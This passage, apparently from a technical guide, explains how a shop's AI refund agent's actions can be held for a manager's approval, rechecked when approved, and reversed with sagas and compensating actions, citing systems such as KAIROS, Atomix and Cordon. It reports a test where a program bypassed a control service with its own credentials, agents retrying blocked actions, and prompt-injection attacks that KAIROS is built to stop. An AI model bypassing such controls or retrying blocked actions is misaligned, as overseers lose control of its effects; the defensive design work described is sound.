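The manager also cannot reuse the key to uphold only part of a refund. Stripe returns an error if the same key arrives with a different amount, so a $60 refund is a new action and needs its own key and record.

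Until someone establishes the outcome, the shop should count the $180 as spent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how releasing the money too early can lead to overspending. Suppose a budget allows two payments, one by worker A and one by worker B. B makes its payment. A's request times out, so the software assumes it failed and returns the allowance, which B then spends. A's original payment then goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. Under their rule, the money stays reserved until there is authenticated confirmation that the payment went through, or proof that it did not and no longer can. If neither ever arrives, the shop permanently writes off the allowance.

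### Checking again when the manager decides

Even a complete record describes only the moment when the harness wrote it, so a refund that has waited overnight needs a second check before release, as in *Faramesh*. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured how often approvals go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. After the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts would have changed, depending on the system. Because some situations change much faster than others, a fixed expiry time is a poor guide to whether an approval still holds.

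Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes a strict rule for this second check. Agents can only submit proposals, and one central service decides which proposals take effect. A proposal contains:

- the task, which here is the customer's complaint;
- the state of the data when the agent started work;
- the facts and rules the action depends on, such as the payment, the order and the returns policy;
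- the versions of the model, tools and checking software;
- the evidence, including the photograph;
- the requested action, a $180 refund.

When the proposal arrives, the service compares the listed facts, rules and software versions with the current ones. If a relevant one has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from current information. Otherwise, the service runs its own check of the proposal. If the proposal passes, the service records the decision and queues the refund in one indivisible step, so a crash can't leave one without the other. A separate program then sends the refund.

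Each effect has a permanent identifier, so an agent that loses the service's reply can submit the same identifier again and get the earlier decision back. The payment company's reply can still go missing, so the last step needs an idempotency key or a manual check. Salas uses software to judge proposals, but in the shop the comparison should run after the manager clicks "approve".

Salas tested the design on one computer with proposals that a model had produced earlier. The service issued 18 commands, which produced exactly 18 effects. A lost reply led to a retry but no duplicate effect. Salas then let a program bypass the service by using its own credentials, which caused eight more effects. The central record contained none of them and still looked complete. Comparing it with the outside system's journal revealed all eight within about 130 milliseconds, but they had already happened. The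 test assumed that the outside journal was complete. A shop could do the same by regularly checking its records against the payment company's list of refunds.

Salas acknowledges that the rule works only if the list of dependencies is complete. If the agent omits the returns policy, a refund under last week's policy may look current. An action can also look outdated when it isn't, because a listed fact can change without affecting the decision.

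### A changed record need not make the action wrong

Databases often give each row a version number that goes up with every change. Before refunding, the harness could check that the order still has the version the agent saw. But a warehouse clerk's note would also raise the number, and it shouldn't stop the refund the way the bank returning the customer's money should. The harness could instead check the conditions that make the refund correct: the customer has paid for the lamp, the shop has refunded nothing and the bank has no open dispute.

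In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on 16 operations in the PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They changed the data just before each action took effect, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the action wrong. In the tests below, a script always proposed the action that had been correct when it read the data. They tested each rule on 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

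| Check made as the action takes effect | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Decisions that led to an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Has anything in the database changed? | 100% | 0% |
| Has this row's version changed? | 80% | 0% |
| Do the action's conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The apparent clear advantage of checking conditions depends on someone having listed the right ones. The researchers also tested five hazards outside their lists, such as an expired approval or a file that another job had just started to use. The condition check let all five through. The two version checks stopped the three that changed the row itself but missed the two that changed other tables.

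This suggests that a shop should check both the conditions and the version. A failed condition should block the refund. If only the version has changed, the harness could show the manager what changed, since the manager is already reviewing the record and can quickly dismiss an irrelevant change such as a clerk's note.

The software also has to check the conditions and write its change in a single step. When it did these separately and the researchers made another change in between, 45.5% of decisions were unsafe, the same as with no check. Such timing is unusual. In tests with realistic timing, at most 0.2% of decisions were unsafe, though even that may be too high for a large payment.

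The harness must also supply the version number itself. In a separate test with 3,456 proposals from three small open models, Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number in the model's proposal, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the check passed. When the harness used the number it had stored at the time of reading, no unsafe change got through.

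The explanation an agent receives when its action is rejected affects whether it tries again. Four small models were told that their action had been blocked, in situations where no retry was safe. They retried 48.2% of the time when the message gave only the fact that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, but only 1.6% of the time when it identified the failed condition and gave its current value.

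### Comparing the approved changes with the actual ones

A correct request with a current approval can still have an unexpected result. The main example in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a business that approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database makes the change and reports success, but an automatic rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. The same could happen with the shop's order record if a new status triggers an email.

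Their system, EffectMatch, also needs the record to list every change that the approved action should make. It runs the action inside an open database transaction and compares the resulting changes, including those made by automatic rules, with the list. If they match, the result is "exact" and EffectMatch makes the changes final. If they differ, the result is "diverged" and EffectMatch rolls everything back. The result is "indeterminate" if EffectMatch can't confirm that it detected every change. Each approval is valid for one execution, so a retry or a second worker can't reuse it.

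The researchers first ran tests on three database tasks for which they had worked out the correct changes in advance. They made the database add a change, omit one or alter a value, while the agent's command stayed the same. Ordinary transactions and a system that checked only the command both let all 27 faulty runs through. EffectMatch stopped all 27 and completed all nine fault-free runs.

In 12 shopping, support and travel tasks, it stopped all 117 runs with a wrong result. It also accepted 27 runs in which the agent had repeated a call without affecting the final state. A simpler method, which rolled back whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 wrong results and rejected 12 of those 27 runs.

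A larger test covered 206 tasks with three runs each. EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results, compared with 597 for the simpler method, and let no wrong ones through. The list of expected changes came from earlier correct runs, so the test shows that the comparison works when someone already has the right answer. The hard part is writing that answer down in advance, which Zhang and colleagues leave to the business. On 18 of the tasks, the comparison typically added a delay of about a millisecond.

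They also show why approving the request is not enough. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, one clean and one with a hidden extra effect, and asked which to allow. It allowed both cases in eight pairs and withheld both in the other 30, so it completed eight clean cases and prevented 30 hidden effects, getting 38 of the 76 cases right. No reviewer with the same information could get more right, because allowing a clean case also means allowing its twin. EffectMatch, which checks the results, got all 76 right.

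Even this design has a gap when the program crashes. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved the correct changes but before it had recorded the result. EffectMatch then held back all the work that depended on those changes. This is safe, but someone still has to find and settle each case.

The comparison offers less protection with outside services. In tests on GitHub, a website for sharing code, EffectMatch detected all 40 unexpected title changes and stopped the next step, but left the wrong titles in place. If the payment company refunded the wrong amount, the shop would likewise find out only after the money had moved.

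## Holding an effect back until it is decided

If the harness holds a refund and an email and the manager then rejects them, the shop only has to delete a queued request and a draft that no outsider has seen. But holding them makes a customer with a genuine claim wait longer for the money, and the agent has to continue as if the refund had been made and the email sent.

### When an agent can continue without the real reply

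An agent can keep working while an effect is held only if it doesn't need the effect's real result. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to sort effects in a security monitor that stands between an agent and everything outside it. The last column applies these classes to the shop.

| Class | How the monitor holds it | What the agent sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stageable | It makes the change in a private copy | The changed copy | Marking the order as returned |
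| Stallable | It keeps the request in a queue | A stand-in reply | Refunding $180, emailing the customer |
| Blocking | It can't, so someone must decide before the request goes out | Nothing until the decision | Buying a damage report |

KAIROS classifies file changes as stageable, web requests that change something as stallable, and web requests that fetch data as blocking. This rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, it treats booking a courier as stallable, but the agent may need the tracking number for its next step. So a developer has to check what each tool returns and whether any later step uses it. The refund can be stalled because Stripe's refund number is used only in the record, and the harness can add it later.

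The stand-in reply should say that the refund is queued and undecided. If it looks like an ordinary success message, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way. Any message that mentions the refund should also be held until a person has decided.

The agent has to stop at a blocking effect. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, pauses the agent at the tool call and saves the tool's name, the proposed values and the reason for the call. It keeps the session open however long the answer takes. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) also saves the proposed values, and it has tools preview what would change before anything runs. A manager could use such a preview for held effects as well.

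### How Atomix settles an effect

In most agent software, an effect becomes final as soon as the tool returns. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that separates the two events. The software groups calls that must succeed or fail together into a transaction, which in the shop would contain the order change, the refund and the email. The transaction then goes through four steps.

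1. **Recording.** A small piece of code around each tool, called an adapter, notes what each call read and what it may change. Every entry carries a number, called an epoch, that fixes its place in the order of work.
2. **Sealing.** Once every call has returned or been cancelled, the software that coordinates the agents declares the transaction complete. If a tool then tries to add another read or effect, Atomix aborts the transaction.
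3. **Checking for earlier work.** The transaction waits until no earlier work on the same data can still arrive.
4. **Committing or aborting.** Atomix either makes all the effects final or discards and undoes them as far as it can.

The third step follows a commit rule. A sealed transaction *T* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ e(*T*) for every *r* in R(*T*).

R(*T*) is everything the transaction read or may change, and e(*T*) is the highest epoch in its record. Each resource *r*, such as one customer's order, has a frontier, a number that never goes down. The coordinating software may raise a frontier to a given epoch only after every transaction with a lower epoch that touches the resource has finished. A transaction can settle once all earlier work on everything it read or may change has finished.

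Suppose one agent is changing the delivery address on the lamp order at epoch 5, and another has prepared the refund at epoch 7. While the address change is unfinished, the order's frontier can't rise above 5, so the refund waits. When the address change commits, the frontier can move to 7. But the refund agent read the order before the address changed, so Atomix detects a newer version number, aborts the refund and schedules a retry. Aborting is safe but unnecessary, since the address doesn't affect a refund for a broken lamp. Zheng and colleagues measured this same weakness in version checks.

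Atomix doesn't hold everything. It treats effects differently according to the class in the adapter's label:

| Class | While the transaction is open | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a database change or a refundable booking | The tool runs at once | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable, such as a local file change | The change waits in a private area | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
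| Irreversible, such as an email or a transfer | The adapter holds the call and tells the agent it is queued | The adapter sends it | The adapter drops it |

Outsiders can therefore see a reversible effect before the transaction commits. If the order page is public, the customer may read "returned, damaged" while the refund is still pending. A shop that wants to keep the change private should label it bufferable and give it a staged copy.

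The commit rule does not test whether the refund is right. When Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 invalid actions, Atomix committed all 22. It committed none after they added a check that can block an action just before the commit. The manager's decision fits naturally at that point, although the researchers tested only software checks there.

### What the tests of Atomix showed

The main test measured recovery from faults. An agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 30 simulated retail tasks in which the researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. A run counted as clean if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates, stray effects or failed reversals. With Atomix, 57% of runs were clean, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives, including an agent with no protection and one that relied on compensating actions.

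A seventh alternative, checkpoint replay, restores a saved state of the workflow and runs it again. It succeeded in 53% of runs, or 16 tasks to Atomix's 17, which is a statistical tie. Atomix's advantage over the other methods also depends on the pattern of faults. When faults came in bursts, at an average rate of about 12%, Atomix completed 20 of 30 tasks cleanly and the unprotected agent completed 18.

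For a second test, which is more relevant to holding, the researchers created 500 cases in which an agent had prepared a message that should not go out, for example because a tool had failed, the data was out of date or a check had rejected the action.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong class | 300 |
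| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also sent all 500 valid messages in a matching set, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Checkpoint replay had tied with Atomix on faults but did badly here because rerunning a workflow can resend its messages.

Two other methods also sent no invalid messages once the researchers had set them up for email. The benefit came from holding the message, which all three methods did, rather than from Atomix's way of ordering work. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix is easier to extend because each new tool needs about 17 lines of code, compared with about 30 or 50 for the other two.

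The zero depends on three assumptions: every call that has an effect goes through an adapter, the adapters' labels are correct, and the coordinating software moves the frontiers only when it should. The researchers deliberately broke the last two. With wrong effect classes, 17 irreversible effects got out in 200 trials. When the adapters listed too little of the data that a call touched, 66 of 200 trials ended with conflicting changes. Listing too much caused no errors but made agents wait for each other more often. When the software moved a frontier too early, all 200 trials committed out of order. Reviewers of the MCP registry disagreed so much about tools in the middle classes that an organization should hold any effect whose class is in doubt.

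Even with correct labels, Atomix can't release two irreversible effects in one indivisible step, because the payment company and the email service don't coordinate. It sends them one after the other, so the second may fail after the first has gone out. It then records what went out and what didn't. The shop can limit the damage by releasing the refund first and the email only once the payment company has confirmed the refund, because a late apology is easier to put right than an email promising money that never arrives.

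### What happens to work built on a refused effect

While the refund is pending, the agent keeps working. It might write "refunded $180" in the staged copy of the order, draft the email and lower the day's sales total. If the manager then refuses the refund, all three will be wrong.

Once the KAIROS monitor holds one effect, it also holds the effects that follow, and it settles them as a group before any can leave. Refusal discards the staged changes and the queued requests, so from the outside it looks as if the agent had never proposed them. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which cancelling a pending tool call also cancels the calls that depended on its output. This rule preserves more unrelated work, such as a corrected spelling in the customer's name, but it needs a reliable record of which step used which result. Hempel and colleagues would like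 to divide their groups in a similar way, but they say this requires a formal definition of when two values share an origin, which matching text can't supply.

The language model is harder to reset. KAIROS treats the agent as a black box, so it can't remove the stand-in reply from the text the model has already read. After a refusal, KAIROS sends the agent a notice listing the withheld effects, with an instruction to continue with the rest of the task. The agent may propose a refused effect again only if the task explicitly requires it. Without the notice, the agent could tell the customer about a refund that never happened.

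The published results come from security work by Hempel and colleagues, who wanted to stop attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. A written policy releases effects whose important values, such as the recipient of a payment, come from trusted sources. A second language model decides on the rest, although the design also allows a person to decide.

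On a standard set of such attacks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. A stricter version, which refused everything the policy could not clear instead of holding it for a decision, was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of the tasks. This is strong evidence for holding doubtful effects rather than refusing them, at least when a decision comes quickly. However, the tools in these tests were simulated. In another test, an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

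Each held effect also made the agent's work harder. In one set of open-ended tasks, where the agent had to work out what to do as it went, the success rate was 90% of its usual level when the agent continued past one held effect and 62% when it continued past two or more. Hempel and colleagues attribute the loss to later steps that needed the missing results, though tasks with several held effects may simply have been harder in other ways.

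The overhead was modest. On the standard attack set, the second model's decisions increased token use (tokens are the word fragments that providers bill for) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. The monitor added about two milliseconds per file operation and about one per web request.

Dependent work can also leave the task through an agent's long-term memory. Suppose an agent saves a note that the lamp order is eligible for a refund, and a second agent reads the note and sends the customer a voucher as an apology. Discarding the first agent's queue would not cancel the voucher. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that treats such a note as tentative until it passes a set of checks, and that records every later note and action derived from it. If someone retracts the note, the software follows these links to revoke conclusions, set summaries aside for rebuilding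 and compensate for reversible actions. If an irreversible action has already happened, the software can only record its effect as leaked.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions while relevant notes are still tentative. Of nine methods tested in 24 simulated refund episodes, only MemTX kept agents on all five models from taking an irreversible action based on a wrong value. But it can follow only recorded links. In one set of harder cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary without naming the source, and every method failed every case. A harness should therefore automatically record what an agent reads rather than rely on the agent to declare it.

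### Decisions that depend on several earlier steps

The example of the secret key in a log file came from Cordon, which Chen and colleagues built to judge several held effects together. Cordon keeps local changes in a private copy that only the agent can read, and puts outgoing actions in an "effect outbox". It gives each tool result an identifier. When the agent summarises a result, writes it to a file or uses it in a message, Cordon adds a link from the old item to the new one. It checks the whole chain before anything becomes final.

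In the shop, the chain would run from the photograph to the agent's description of it, then to the refund, then to the email. A manager who sees only the email will probably find it polite and accurate. The chain shows that the refund and the email both depend on a single reading of one photograph, so the manager needs to check that reading.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, such as ones where a routine cleanup command would delete many files. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. The researchers also tried nine kinds of existing defence on five tasks each. These stopped the effect in 14 tasks, missed it in 26 and noticed it too late in five. Cordon stopped it in all 45. They designed the tasks around the risks that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score shows that the checks work as intended but is little evidence of how Cordon would handle risks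 nobody anticipated. On two sets of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

When the test setup approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 22.7%. Excluding approval waits, tasks with Cordon were about a quarter faster than tasks without it, largely because Cordon stopped long harmful runs early. A shop whose tasks are mostly legitimate is unlikely to see that saving. Its approvals may also take much longer than the few seconds they took in the test, for example when a refund has to wait until Monday for a manager.

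Software can follow a chain of steps more easily than a person can. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on how to present approval requests, with 20 volunteers for each interface. Reviewers got no better at catching violations that depended on several intermediate steps. The paper suggests that a single statement of the consequences may be too compressed, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step account. An automatic gate, by contrast, reduced the share of unsafe effects that went ahead by about 40 percentage points with no human input. The volunteers weren't professional reviewers, and half of the proposals they saw were malicious, a far higher share than a shop would normally see.

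The paper recommends letting software decide the cases it can and sending the uncertain ones to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. For the lamp, software can check that the refund doesn't exceed the price and that the email goes to the customer who complained. It could then prompt the manager to check whether the lamp in the photograph is the one the shop sold.

### When the decision takes hours or days

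Atomix, KAIROS and Cordon settle effects by automatic rules or by a decision that arrives while the agent is still running, but a manager may take a weekend to decide.

A hold that long has to survive restarts. Cordon saves its outbox to disk, so a pending message is still pending after a crash. If a message may already have gone out, Cordon doesn't send it again unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If a crash interrupts a command, a person has to work out how far it got. The agent's session may also have ended by the time the manager decides, so the agent can't be notified of a refusal. The harness should write the refusal into the customer's record, where the next agent to handle the complaint will read it.

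More work also comes to depend on the undecided effect. If managers ratify 90% of held effects and each decision is independent, work that depends on one of them has a 90% chance of surviving, and work that depends on ten has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real decisions are not independent, since a manager who doubts the photograph will reject everything based on it, but long chains of dependent work are clearly risky.

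A rule from Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, can help to decide when an agent should stop and wait. Fareed was interested in starting a step early on a guess about the previous step's result. The expected value of doing so is

EV = *P* × *V* − (1 − *P*) × *C*,

where *P* is the chance that the guess is right, *V* is the value of the time saved and *C* is the cost of the work wasted if it is wrong. Here the guess would be that the manager ratifies everything the work depends on. Suppose that having the next piece of work ready early is worth $1 and that the work costs $1 in model use. After one undecided effect, the expected value is 0.90 − 0.10 = $0.80. After ten, it is 0.35 − 0.65 = −$0.30, so the agent should wait. An operator who cares more about cost than speed can require a value well above zero.

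The formula counts only wasted computing, so Fareed applies it only to steps that have no outside effect, that can be repeated without changing the final result, or whose effects stay behind a barrier until the guess is confirmed. The agent must not email the customer before the manager approves, however likely approval is.

Long holds can also block other people. Under Atomix's rule, every later transaction on the lamp order has to wait for the undecided refund, even if it only corrects the delivery address. When Mohammadi and colleagues stopped a frontier from advancing, all 200 transactions in the test got stuck. Because each resource has its own frontier, work on other orders would continue. With a single lock for everything, the delay in their tests grew to about 2.4 seconds per task for 64 agents, even without a person in the loop.

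Locking the order in the database would be no better, because a clerk who tried to add a note on Saturday would have to wait until Monday. A program might give up long before then. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a program that found a row locked gave up after 250 milliseconds.

The KAIROS prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time. That group has to be decided as soon as another effect needs a separate hold or the task ends. If the manager won't answer until Monday, the agent would stop at that point. The manager would also get repeated requests about the same untrusted value, such as an address from an email, because approving one use doesn't clear the next. A second language model can keep answering such requests, but a manager would soon stop reading them.

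A shop can avoid most of the waiting by not locking the order while a refund is undecided. The harness stores the proposal and its evidence, and everyone else can keep changing the order. When the manager approves, the harness opens a new transaction, checks that the conditions for the refund still hold and sends the refund within seconds. This is close to Salas's design. The drawback is that the manager will sometimes approve a refund that can no longer go ahead because someone else has changed the order.

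Some resources need to be reserved while an effect is held. If two agents each hold a $180 refund on the same lamp, both may look valid until one goes through. The harness can reserve $180 of the order's refundable balance without locking the address or the notes. It can also reserve the last replacement lamp in the warehouse, but that may stop another customer from buying it today. The longer a decision is likely to take, the stronger the case for letting an effect that needs a reservation go ahead and reversing it later if necessary.

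## Acting now and reversing later: sagas and compensating actions

If the shop lets its agent refund the customer at once, the customer doesn't wait and everyone else can still work on the order, but the manager may later have to get the money back. Database researchers worked out a method for acting first and reversing later in the 1980s, while trying to stop long transactions from holding up short ones. A long transaction locks its data until it finishes, just as a locked order would keep a clerk from adding a note until Monday.

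In *SAGAS* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed writing a long-running task as a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. Each step takes effect and releases its data immediately, so other transactions can run between steps. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to "amend a partial execution".

Engineers later applied the method to tasks that no single database controls. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* gives the example of a travel service that books a trip through several other services, each with its own data. The shop's agent has the same problem because the shop's orders and Stripe's refunds are in different systems, and nothing can commit or roll back both together.

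### Which sequences can occur

Call the steps T₁ to Tₙ, and pair each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. A saga allows only two kinds of sequence:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁, where 0 ≤ *k* < *n*.

Here *k* is the number of steps that finished before something went wrong. In the shop, T₁ changes the order record, T₂ refunds $180 and T₃ sends the email. If the email service rejects the message, the saga runs C₂ and then C₁. T₃ needs no compensating action, because each step is a small transaction that has no effect if it fails.

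That assumption is less safe for an agent than for a database. If the reply to the refund request is lost, the harness has to check whether the refund went through before deciding whether to run C₂.

Database researchers call undoing the finished steps backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system keeps those steps, retries the failed one and carries on to Tₙ. If the email service is down for ten minutes after a correct refund, the shop should retry the email rather than take back the $180. Forward recovery works only if the failed step will eventually succeed, which rules out a refund to an account that no longer exists. Once a saga has begun to compensate, it usually has to finish all the compensating actions, because stopping halfway leaves the shop in neither the old state nor the new one.

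### Why compensating is not rolling back

A rollback discards changes that other users have not yet seen, but a saga's steps are visible as soon as they finish, and other people can act on them. Between the refund and its reversal, the warehouse might set aside a replacement lamp, the bookkeeper might close the day's accounts and the customer might spend the money.

DevPath's course page *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* describes the guarantee as all of the transactions succeeding or none of them, which is too strong. "Amend" describes compensation better, because a reversed refund leaves two entries on the customer's card statement, whereas a rollback would leave none.

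Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) analyzed compensating actions mathematically in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. One strict test of a compensating action compares two histories. In one, the step runs, other people make later changes, and then the compensating action runs. In the other, only the later changes happen. If both histories end in the same state, the compensating action has removed the step's effects and kept everyone else's changes.

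Suppose the shop had given the customer $180 in store credit instead of a card refund. The credit raised the customer's balance from $20 to $200, and the customer then spent $15, leaving $185. Without the agent's credit, the balance would now be $5. Restoring the saved balance of $20 fails the test because it gives back the $15 the customer has spent. Subtracting $180 from the current balance passes because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order.

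But if the customer had spent $50, subtracting $180 would leave a balance of −$30. Without the credit, the balance could not have become negative, because a customer with $20 could not have made that purchase. Changing the balance alone therefore doesn't undo all the effects of the credit. The shop also has to cancel the purchase, or accept that the customer owes it $30.

So a compensating action can meet this test if it gives the same result whether it runs before or after the later changes, and if nobody made those changes because of the step. Software can often check the first condition for a database field, but a person usually has to check the second by finding out why the warehouse set the lamp aside.

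### Rules for building a saga

The harness has to save the old value before it acts, because that value may not be available afterwards. It should save only what a reversal needs. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair failures in cloud computing systems. For each change, the software puts the action, the affected component and that component's earlier state on a stack. It can then restore that component without resetting the whole system. In the shop, the harness should save the order's status and not the entire record, so that a later reversal doesn't delete the clerk's note.

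Compensating actions normally run in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then puts credit in it, the credit has to come out before the account can close. The order should follow which steps depend on which, rather than when they ran. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe RAC, an add-on for existing agent software that works out these dependencies from its log and undoes each step before any step it depended on.

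A crash can interrupt a reversal, so each compensating action must be safe to repeat. Setting the order's status to "delivered" twice does no harm, but charging a card twice does. RAC marks a log entry as compensated once the action has run, which helps a restarted program resume where it stopped. The mark doesn't help if the program crashes after charging the card but before marking the entry. The charge therefore needs its own idempotency key, saved before the first attempt.

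A step that nobody can compensate for should come last, after every step that might fail has succeeded. In the shop, that step is the email. This order isn't enough when the manager reviews the complaint later, because the email has already gone out by then. The shop can hold the email until the manager decides, or have the agent write something that will stay true whatever the decision, such as "We have refunded $180 while we review your photograph."

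Records that other people read need the same caution. Until the manager decides, the order's status should be "return under review" rather than "returned, damaged", and the accounts should list the refund as provisional. Warehouse staff then know not to send a replacement. Unlike a lock, these labels let the clerk add a note, but they work only if people and programs check them.

### Rejecting the refund two days later

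Suppose the shop follows none of this advice about the email or the status. On Monday morning the agent changes the order, refunds $180 and sends the confirmation. On Tuesday a warehouse clerk adds a note to the order. On Wednesday the manager sees that the photograph shows the wrong lamp and rejects the refund.

| Monday | Compensating action on Wednesday | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
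| T₁: status changed to "returned, damaged" | C₁: change the status back to "delivered", if it still has the agent's value, and leave the note alone | Staff may have acted on the wrong status and need to know |
| T₂: $180 refunded | C₂: charge $180 under a new idempotency key | Two entries on the card statement, or an unpaid debt if the charge fails |
| T₃: refund confirmed by email | C₃: send a correction | The customer has read both messages |

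Undoing the steps in reverse order sends the correction email first, which fits Checkout.com's advice to tell the customer before taking a new payment. If the manager had rejected the refund within minutes, staff might still have been able to cancel it, so they should have tried that before sending the email.

The correction should identify the earlier message, withdraw its promise, explain that the lamp in the photograph doesn't match the one on the order, and give the amount and date of the planned charge. It should also invite the customer to send another photograph, because an honest customer may have attached the wrong file. The agent can draft this message, but the harness should hold the draft for the manager so that the shop doesn't send a second unreviewed email.

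Once the correction is sent, the shop should give the customer time to answer before it charges the card. If the customer sends a picture showing that the correct lamp is broken, the manager can stop the reversal and ratify the refund. The saga will then have run C₃ but not C₂ or C₁, which the original scheme doesn't allow, and the shop will need to send one more email. A program that ran all three compensating actions without pausing would have taken the money back from a customer who was entitled to it.

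The charge to the card may also fail. The record should then read "reversal unfinished", not "reversed", until the customer pays some other way or the manager writes off the $180. The manager can uphold part of the refund only if the harness stored C₂ as a procedure with an adjustable amount.

### What a late decision adds

In the original sequences, *k* is always smaller than *n*. Compensating actions follow a failure partway through, and once Tₙ has finished, the saga is over. A late rejection needs one more sequence:

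T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁.

A saga also normally compensates because a program reported an error while the task was running, whereas on Wednesday every program in the shop has reported success and only the manager knows that something is wrong. The harness therefore has to keep the saga open after the agent has finished, and the compensating actions have to remain valid, authorised and affordable until the manager decides.

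The first step in keeping compensating actions valid is to record the details they depend on. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a system for planning with several agents, logs each booking's confirmation number, price, cancellation policy and cancellation deadline, along with the model's reasons for its choices and the alternatives it considered. Chang and Geng argue that this makes compensation reliable even when the original agent is no longer available. The record does let a later program find the right booking to cancel. But a hotel's deadline can still pass or a customer's card can expire, so the harness should check regularly that each compensating action would still work, and alert the manager before one stops working.

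An agent's authority to reverse an action can also expire before the reversal is needed. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that a rule permitting an action under some condition should also permit its compensation if the condition later turns out to be false. For example, a rule that allows refunds for broken lamps would also allow taking the money back if the lamp wasn't the shop's. In the same design, every delegation of authority has a time limit, and nobody can delegate more authority than they hold. An agent permitted to issue refunds until Monday evening may therefore lack the authority to reverse one on Wednesday.

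The shop would be safer letting a separate program run only the reversals that the manager has approved. Giving the agent a longer permission would leave it able to charge customers' cards for days after its task had ended. Tallam's implied permission seems reasonable for restoring a database field, but charging someone's card is more intrusive than refunding it, and a manager should approve the charge explicitly.

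Suppose managers reject 10% of refunds and half of the new charges to recover the money fail. Issuing a $180 refund immediately then loses 0.10 × 0.50 × $180 = $9 on average, before counting staff time. A shop might happily accept that loss to give honest customers their money two days sooner. At the same rates, a $4,000 refund would lose $200 on average, so holding it for approval looks better. These rates are invented, but a shop could measure its own. It should expect them to get worse the longer managers take to decide.

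### Does undoing help agents?

The clearest evidence comes from STRATUS, which works without a human decision. One agent detects a failure in a cloud system, another diagnoses it, a third tries a repair and a fourth undoes repairs that make things worse. The software measures how bad a state *s* is with a severity score,

μ(*s*) = w₁|*A*| + w₂|*V*| + w₃|*L*|,

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service commitments and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. The repair agent saves the current state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the repair stays. If it is higher, the software restores the saved state.

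Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that, except during a repair attempt, the severity never rises above its starting value. The software keeps a repair only if it didn't raise the severity, and undoing a repair returns the severity to its previous value. The proof assumes that undo restores the saved state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time.

It also covers only the states between attempts. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Other agents never see the higher values, but people using the cloud service at that moment might well notice.

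They tested the system on 13 simulated failures using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no retry | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying was almost useless unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. The set of 13 problems is small, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise from three to nine. A second set of tests is less convincing. STRATUS repaired nine of 18 failures, but in eight problems it exploited artificial faults that disappeared when the affected components restarted. Real hardware faults and bad settings often survive a restart.

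Cloud systems are also unusually easy to restore. On Kubernetes, the platform the researchers used, an operator describes the desired state and the software tries to reach it, so undoing a change mostly means resubmitting the old description. Payment companies offer nothing similar. A shop also has no severity score, and the number of open complaints would be a poor substitute because it would fall after a mistaken refund.

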